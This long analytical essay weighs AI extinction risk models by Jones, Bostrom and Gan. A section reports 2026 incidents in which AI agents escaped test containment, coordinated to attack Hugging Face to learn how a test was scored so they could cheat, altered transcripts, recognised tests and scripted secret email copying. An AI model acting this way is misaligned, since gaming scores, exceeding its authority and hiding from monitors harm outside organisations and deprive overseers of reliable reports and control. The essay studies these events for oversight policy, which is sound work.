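AI is more worrying than social media in other ways. A feed chooses among things people have made, and a person still has to act on what it shows, whereas an agent can act by itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in search of test answers didn't need to persuade anyone, and they too seem to have pursued a measurable score at the expense of what their developers wanted. An engagement algorithm with the same fault can waste someone's evening or make them miserable, but it can't break into another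 company's computers, as a capable agent can.

Social media companies also had time to correct their mistakes. Meta can add a time limit or hide the number of likes within months, although nothing it does now can help the families who say that its products contributed to a child's death. MIRI argues that people who lost control of a superintelligence might get no second try. Suing after harm appears is a slow way to regulate a social network, and it could fail completely against such a danger. Lawsuits deter companies only from harms they could be made to pay for. Meta can pay its settlement with the states from its annual revenue of $201 billion, but no lab could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe.

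## How much risk the benefits are worth

If nobody could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, people have to decide in advance how much risk of one to accept. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and Nick Bostrom have each modeled this decision. Jones weighs the risk of extinction against faster economic growth, and Bostrom weighs it against much longer lives. Both imagine a single decision-maker acting for everyone, so neither model includes competition between labs.

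### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone in any year that people use it. He asks how many years they should use it. The paper, published in a journal in 2024, is unrelated to Harris and Raskin's talk of the same title.

How much risk is acceptable depends on how much a year of life is worth. Economists often value an American life at about $10 million. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, which makes each year worth $250,000, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

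Suppose the annual risk is 1%. Using the AI for one more year raises consumption in every later year by 10%. It also creates a 1% chance of losing all those years, and because each is worth six years' consumption, the expected loss equals 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so people should carry on. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and the expected loss grows with it. They should stop when:

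value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk

With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, whether they start rich or poor. If today's consumption counts as 1, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, which means people consume about 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years if consumption grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

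Many economists think the value of extra money falls faster than log utility implies. They measure how fast it falls with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If risk aversion is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's level. That value is 6 today and reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's level. People would use the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 3, they would stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

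If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so even under log utility people should never switch the AI on, instead of running it for 40 years. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so his results are better evidence of which factors matter than of what anyone should do.

### Why longer lives change the answer

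With risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life has a limit, however rich people become. On Jones's scale, a year is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. That is 6 today and 6.5 if consumption doubles. It can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make each year only one-sixth better than it is now.

Extending life does not run into this limit. In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single chance of extinction when people switch the AI on. He then adds up the welfare of everyone over time:

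welfare = 7/(d + m) − 1/(d + m + g)

Here d is the rate at which he discounts the future (1%), m is the annual death rate and g is economic growth. He assumes a death rate of 1% and growth of 2% without AI. The highest risk worth taking is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it.

| Outcome if nobody goes extinct | Sum | Welfare | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 | 325 | |
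| 10% growth | 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 7/0.02 | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 | 458 | 29% |

More money makes each year of life slightly better, but a lower death rate adds years, which are what extinction would take away. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) writes, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." In the model, only the total risk of dying matters, whatever the cause.

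Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. This is a weakness, because many people think extinction would be much worse and would accept less risk than the table suggests.

When Jones discounts the future less, the highest extinction risk he finds acceptable for infinite wealth alone falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction destroys more that he values. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. These figures, however, compare using AI now with never using it. If people could build a safer AI later, those generations could have their longer lives without anyone taking the higher risk now. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and only then apply calculations like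 his.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) mostly counts years of life rather than money. He proposes comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery instead of Russian roulette, the more common comparison. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

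He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If superintelligence kept everybody's death rate that low, people would live another 1,400 years on average, because 1 divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if:

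(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% also depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which he treats as a medium value. At that rate, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 count as about 33, so the threshold falls to 44%. It rises to 72% if life after superintelligence is twice as good.

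### How long to wait

The threshold compares only launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom mainly asks whether to launch it later, when it might be safer.

Suppose launching today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would cut it to 45%, a gain of five percentage points. The cost is that about one person in 40 would die during the year. Half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the real cost is only about 1.25 points, and waiting is clearly better. If the risk is 20%, a year's research gains two points and also costs about two. The exact rule is to launch when the risk falls to:

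(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

In this formula m₀ is today's death rate (0.025), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and r is how fast research reduces the risk (0.105 for a tenth a year). The result is 18.6%. Starting from 50%, reaching it takes 9.4 years. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these delays:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
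|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast safety research shortens the best delay because the work is soon finished, and very slow research can shorten it because waiting reduces the risk so little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a delay that could last decades. In this version of Bostrom's model, that would make sense only if the initial risk were close to 100%. But with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, adding a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

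The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, then under the formula someone with ten years left to live should prefer a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want superintelligence soon, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should move faster.

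### Why he would move fast and then pause

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a steady rate. Until researchers have an AI capable enough to launch, they can only study weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects this to bring rapid progress at first, then slower progress as they solve the easier problems.

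In one of his examples, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, and then 5% a year. If the system existed today and had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best choice would be to pause for 1.3 years, until the fast progress ended. If it would normally take five years to build, he would build it as soon as possible and then take the same pause. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

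The advice resembles Amodei's argument that today's models make safety research more productive, but it assumes that the system is harmless during the pause, because Bostrom's model puts all the danger from AI at the moment of launch. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, so a system dangerous enough to need a pause might also escape during the pause. If so, building the system sooner would bring forward the danger as well as the safety research.

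### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* quotes its best-known summary, "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the loss of all future generations does not make it worse. Haggstrom finds Bostrom's choice of this view strange because his earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

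In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this view is correct. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible ethical theory, and that philosophers can learn something by examining each part separately. That justifies doing the calculation but not acting on it alone, because even modest concern for future generations can change the result. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the calculation gives a wait of 8 months. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations, they would wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

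On the opposite view, every possible future person counts equally, so people alive today hardly matter and almost any delay that reduces the risk is worthwhile. Few people would want governments to follow that rule either.

Another objection is that Bostrom assumes superintelligence would extend life enormously, when the medical benefits of AI so far are modest. But doubting this assumption is not enough to avoid his conclusion. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise left them with 40, their life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold would still be 77%. A 1,400-year life raises the average so much that, by this calculation, even a small chance of it justifies a very dangerous launch.

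A stronger version of this objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would matter. He writes that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Research on ageing is therefore valuable partly because it could reduce what people lose by waiting.

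Haggstrom's most serious complaint is that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He thinks developers should at least have the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population". He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the options. He thinks people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it.

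He is right about that, but a patient can reasonably refuse an operation even if it would lengthen life on average. The analogy therefore supports showing people the calculation rather than launching superintelligence on their behalf.

The 97% threshold is also not an acceptable level of risk. At a risk of 96%, launching would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but everyone would almost certainly die at once. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under that reading, the model would justify killing 96 of every 100 people so that the other four could live for 1,400 years, which most people would consider monstrous.

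Even someone who cared only about life expectancy should not launch just because the risk is below the 97% threshold. If the risk is 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, launching immediately gives each person an expected 700 years of life, while waiting 9.4 years gives about 910.

Bostrom concedes that few people would flip a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. He therefore tries versions of the model in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The best delay is usually longer in these versions, but not by much. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. For example, a badly designed pause could push development towards less careful countries, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Haggstrom thinks such disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a conclusion that politicians might take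 literally.

### Paying to make the risk smaller

A patient who would accept a 5% risk of dying in surgery would still pay for a surgeon who could reduce it to 1%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. The calculation counts only people alive today.

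It is harder to say how much safety the money would buy. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade, which is low compared with many expert estimates. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In his model, the best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%. In a third of them the best amount is zero, usually because the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it.

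The 15.8% looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending that share of income for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' income, or at least $88,000 per person at his figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. It would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million a life is worth only $33,000 per person. The March 2025 draft appears to include ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost.

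Correcting for this makes the result depend even more on the size of the risk. With the other assumptions unchanged, spending would pay for itself only if the risk were above about 2.4%. A 10% risk would still be a good reason to spend heavily, but a 1% risk would justify spending only if safety research were more effective than Jones assumes.

### Which numbers could settle the disagreement

Bostrom's delays and Jones's budgets both depend on how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper studies a rule that limits the monthly chance of catastrophe to about 1% while delaying AI by no more than a year. Using figures based largely on the AI Futures Project's judgments, it estimates that researchers would have to make the final system 57 times safer, or halve the danger almost six times. If a lab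 used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about three months, for a total of 17 months.

The rule allows development to take up to 30 months. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would rise from 17 months to 34, and no lab could meet both limits. Gan writes that Amodei's optimism about today's models is not "a number a regulator can rely on".

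Researchers could record how often each new model deceives its users or resists correction, and test how much a particular safety method helps and how much computing power it needs. They could also check whether a method that works on one model still works on its more capable successor. Estimating the chance of extinction from those results would still require judgment, because nobody can repeat the development of advanced AI many times and count how often it ends in extinction.

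Medical trials can gradually show how much AI extends life, but they cannot show whether people could live for 1,400 years. Economists can estimate risk aversion from people's choices about money and danger, but nobody has had to choose between today's income and 55 times as much. Surveys could test Haggstrom's guess about how much risk people would accept for a much longer life.

Someone can accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still reject the gamble because of their views on how much future generations matter, or on whether a majority may risk the lives of people who refuse. Measurement can't settle those questions. But many people on both sides would change their minds if they learned that the risk was 1% or 50%, and learning that requires evidence about how AI systems behave.

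## Whether today's AI systems can be kept under control

Labs temporarily lost control of some of their AI agents several times in 2026. People who want to keep building AI see faults in the incident reports that engineers found early and can correct, while people who want to stop read the same reports as signs that AI is outgrowing people's ability to supervise it.

### The incidents

The most serious incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat, and that some took part after recognising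 that the attack was outside their task.

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes AI agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during testing. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 such actions, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

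More cases emerged in the autumn. India's cybersecurity agency said that models under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations, none of which had noticed (The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says*, 2026). OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations that may have been affected by its models (thezvi, *What Also Happened*).

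A week before it noticed the incident, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability. In October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 attacked the software project.

A newer model that attacks less often in tests is not necessarily safer, because it may only be better at spotting them. In April AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name, despite measures meant to prevent this. In a hypothetical example, an older model attacks in 40 of 100 runs and a newer one in 10 of 100. If the newer model mentions a test in 60 runs and never attacks in those, all 10 attacks come from the other 40 runs, a rate of 25%. The improvement when the model does not suspect a test would then be 15 percentage points, half of the 30 that the overall results suggest. It could be smaller still, since a model may recognise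 a test without mentioning it.

Newer models are not reliably safer. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

### How agents behave in groups

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another. More than 50 of them joined a conversation within a few hours of its first message. One agent that joined later coordinated much of the work and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to that agent.

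The models' habit of communicating probably came from training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had trained models to work in teams on a shared task, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Such cases were rare in training, but serious ones became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

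Limiting which AI agents can communicate could prevent a lot of cheating, even without making any individual agent more honest. Suppose each cheating agent is in contact with three honest ones and persuades 40% of them to cheat. Each cheater then creates 1.2 new cheaters on average, and cheating keeps spreading until no honest agents are left. If each cheater can reach only two honest agents, it creates 0.8 new cheaters on average, and cheating dies out.

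None of the 1,200 agents reported the misconduct to OpenAI, according to a former OpenAI safety worker in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*. Some agents refused to take part, and one interfered with the transfer of private data, but the others carried on. Another agent paused because it had no authority for its next step, then went ahead when a different agent gave it permission.

### The case that engineers can fix these faults

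Optimists draw much of their evidence from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Many were impossible, and training had given the agents too little reason to stop and say so. The attack did not help the agents, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

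OpenAI had also left its main protections off. It wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT. When it later added these, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but they were not running on this test. OpenAI calculates that its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

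AISI made similar mistakes. According to Cyber Daily, it set tasks with no apparent solution and did not tell the models to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether trained models needed that instruction. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that security researchers had long expected escapes like these. His group had published designs for stronger containment a year earlier, when some people dismissed the danger as science fiction.

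On this view, developers can reward agents for admitting that a task is impossible, teach them to distrust instructions from unknown agents, and keep the monitors on. OpenAI says it is doing all of this. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

These are sensible repairs, but a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when labs run tens of thousands of agents, as in the Hugging Face test. If one agent in ten would attack without safeguards, one in 1,000 would attack with them, and a test with 20,000 agents would still produce 20 attackers. Even one might be enough if it can draw in others, as happened in July. OpenAI also judged its monitors on an incident it had already studied, and a new kind of misconduct could be harder to catch.

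### The case that oversight is falling behind

People who are more worried point to how long it took anyone to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who responded to a related failure in early July did not know how much that team's observations mattered, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Its security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. According to the former OpenAI employee, Anthropic and Meta found their own hacking incidents only after OpenAI's became public.

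Monitoring also relies on records that an agent might falsify. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. If future models learned to reason without writing down anything incriminating, monitoring would lose most of its value.

Independent investigators also face limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which decided what period and questions they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming and that, except where the report notes it, it removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

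Fixing one safety problem can also create another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads.

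Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI for many years, told the Hindustan Times summit in November that significant losses of control were already happening, so far in cyberspace, and could easily happen in financial markets. He asked how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. The incidents are good evidence that losses of control are already happening. They are weaker evidence that people will be unable to keep power over AI, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

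Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to both ways of describing the attack. They think words such as "rogue" draw attention away from the managers who decided how to design the test and what protections to use. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating, and an inquiry that looks only at the models' behaviour could give OpenAI its defence. This is a fair warning for the optimists. If the attack happened because OpenAI did not use protections it already had, it shows that a company may know how to control a system and still not do it.

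### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They reject the idea that AI is like a new species that people must either align or never build. They first set out their view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that worries about extinction were valid, but that bottlenecks would spread AI's effects over decades.

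They distinguish what a system can do from what people allow it to do. A company can give an accounting agent access to invoices but not to the bank account, record everything it does and require a person to approve large payments. These protections do not require the agent to have good values. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that control without alignment will not be enough. It also rejects their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

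In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply their view of AI as a normal technology to the summer's incidents. They present it as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. At more than 13,000 words, the essay is their most substantial work on safety since their original essay on AI as normal technology, so they clearly do not think the incidents are trivial.

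Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had tried to control its agents from outside, by isolating them, and they got out. But OpenAI had not used its monitors, so the attack was a poor test of several protections working together. The attack also shows a limit to the argument from slow adoption. Hospitals may take decades to reorganise around AI, but an agent can break into a company that has never adopted it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that human attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change before they cause harm.

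For that reason Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. In May 2026 they argued against "extraordinary" intervention in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay. They define such intervention as measures that restrict an activity before it has done demonstrated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible, or bypass normal lawmaking. They think attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading would be brittle, because rival countries can match the best models within months and there is no equivalent of enriched uranium to guard. By their own criteria, a law requiring labs to monitor agents during tests would be fairly ordinary, because the labs' own agents have already caused harm.

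In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework would hold unless there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. By September, Amodei thought such self-improvement had begun. Narayanan's position can still hold if so, because he doubts that any milestone inside a lab would suddenly transform the economy. It would be harder to defend if AI began to improve faster than people could build protections against it.

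### What experts' estimates can show

Estimates of AI risk often mix up different disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Someone could, without contradiction, give a catastrophe a 20% chance and an existential disaster a 1% chance.

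For *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in 2023. Rendall and colleagues cite its estimate of a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power caused by AI was 5%, but the average was about 16% because a minority gave much higher figures.

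Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was higher, at 10%. The two medians cannot both be right, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. The second group gave higher estimates because the wording reminded them of a way it could happen. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and they answered before AI agents could do most of what they can do now.

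Forecasters with good records are more sceptical. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and still disagreed. Skill at shorter-term forecasting may not carry over to this question, and people who choose to work on AI risk may be unusually worried to begin with.

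Events will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose someone thinks the risk of disaster is equally likely to be 10% or 50% a decade, spread evenly over the years. If five years pass without one, the odds shift only to about 57 to 43 in favour of the lower figure. In the title of a 2024 essay (listed in *At a glance*), Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call such probabilities too unreliable to inform policy.

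The surveys should not be ignored, because they show that many people who know the technology well, including Hubinger at Anthropic, take the danger seriously. They cannot show whether the risk is 1% or 20%, so nobody should put the median into a formula like Bostrom's and trust the result, but a government does not need a precise figure to require better tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, was published in February. It reported that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and it did not settle on one probability. It judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape control and leave people no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas such as working on their own. The July attack is consistent with both parts of that judgment. The report also warned that models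 had become better at telling tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. The same problem arose two months later, when the agent identified AISI from inside a test.

### What would change people's minds

Optimists should become more worried if serious incidents continue with the monitors on. OpenAI's most advanced model escaped its containment again on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. However, thezvi, usually a harsh critic, thinks the company now responds much faster. It would be a worse sign if agents learned to get past monitors that read their reasoning, or if models behaved better only in tests they could recognise.

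People who think oversight is failing should be reassured if labs caught misconduct within minutes, before it reached anyone outside the lab, and independent evaluators confirmed this. They should also take notice if attack rates fell from one generation of models to the next in realistic tests on large groups of agents. Those tests would need to include misconduct that developers had not trained the models to avoid, because a fix that works only on a past failure is weak evidence about future ones.

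Good behaviour alone would not persuade MIRI, which argues that a system too weak to take over has good reason to behave. Progress in reading a model's internal workings would address that argument more directly. To test this progress, researchers could build models with hidden goals, as Hubinger proposed in 2023, and ask a separate team to find the goals without being told what to look for. If such teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, MIRI's claim that nobody can tell what a model is pursuing would be much harder to defend. If they began to fail, the labs would have less reason to trust any test of how their models behave.

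## Whether one more careful lab makes the race safer

Searching a model for hidden goals takes time, and a lab that fears being overtaken has less of it. Amodei's strategy therefore works only if a careful lab does more good by improving its rivals' safety practices than harm by making them hurry. Several researchers have tried to work out how much competition adds to the danger, and the history of OpenAI and Anthropic offers some evidence about how labs affect their rivals' speed and safety practices.

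### Why racing raises risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

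The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety a little, it is more likely to win, but its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when:

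safety = importance of ability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

The importance of ability is the gap between the best and worst possible teams. When the gap is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners on safety gains little. If importance and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it worries less about what its AI would do if the team won, but it gains as much as before from cutting corners.

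Lowering enmity to 0.5 would cut the chance of disaster with three teams from 67% to 33%, and two teams would take no risks. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead is a promise of low enmity.

Knowing more about rivals makes this race more dangerous. If everyone's ability is public and enmity is 1, a team that leads by 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. The chance of disaster with two teams is then 67% instead of 50%.

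Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that more teams make the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own ability but not the others', only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more opponents. With an importance of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, their formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

These teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

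In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival reacts. Real labs respond to each other constantly, so this model is probably a better guide to the value of openness than one in which each team chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to hold back, so a careful lab can also help by speeding up that progress. But even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race if both firms expect one.

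### What a third lab adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding labs. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy what all of them hope to earn. Otherwise, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning.

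Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up from month to month. If the total is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Three racing labs reach a total of 1.39, which makes the chance 75%.

Suppose one of three evenly matched labs is deciding whether to arrive a month later. Waiting has two costs:

- **Later income:** money that arrives a month later is worth 0.25% less.
- **A smaller chance of the prize:** the lab's chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, from one in three. The prize is worth three times what a lab earns without it, so the lab's expected earnings fall by 2.5%.

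The lab will therefore wait only if its delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.0275, which raises its expected earnings enough to cover the 2.75% it loses. The reduction protects the other two labs equally, but the lab ignores that benefit when deciding whether to wait.

One lab produces a third of the danger, so if all three waited, hazard would fall by three times as much, or about 0.083. Gan writes this as 8.3% a month. Racing labs turn down any delay that would do less good than that. The 8.3% has three parts:

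| Why a racing lab refuses to wait | Hazard reduction required per month |
|---|---|
| Later income is worth less | 0.25% |
| The lab ignores the danger to the other two labs | 0.5% |
| Waiting makes it less likely to win the prize | 7.5% |

If a rule slowed every lab equally, none would lose ground, and they would jointly benefit from a month's delay whenever it reduced risk by more than 0.25%. When they compete, the labs require a risk reduction 33 times as large before they accept the same delay.

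With more labs, each has more rivals to beat and ignores a larger share of the harm it could cause, so all of them go faster:

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

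For these figures, Gan assumed that the total danger at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing. When Gan instead let each new lab add its own danger, the total risk still rose with each added lab, from one to five.

### What one lab can do by holding back

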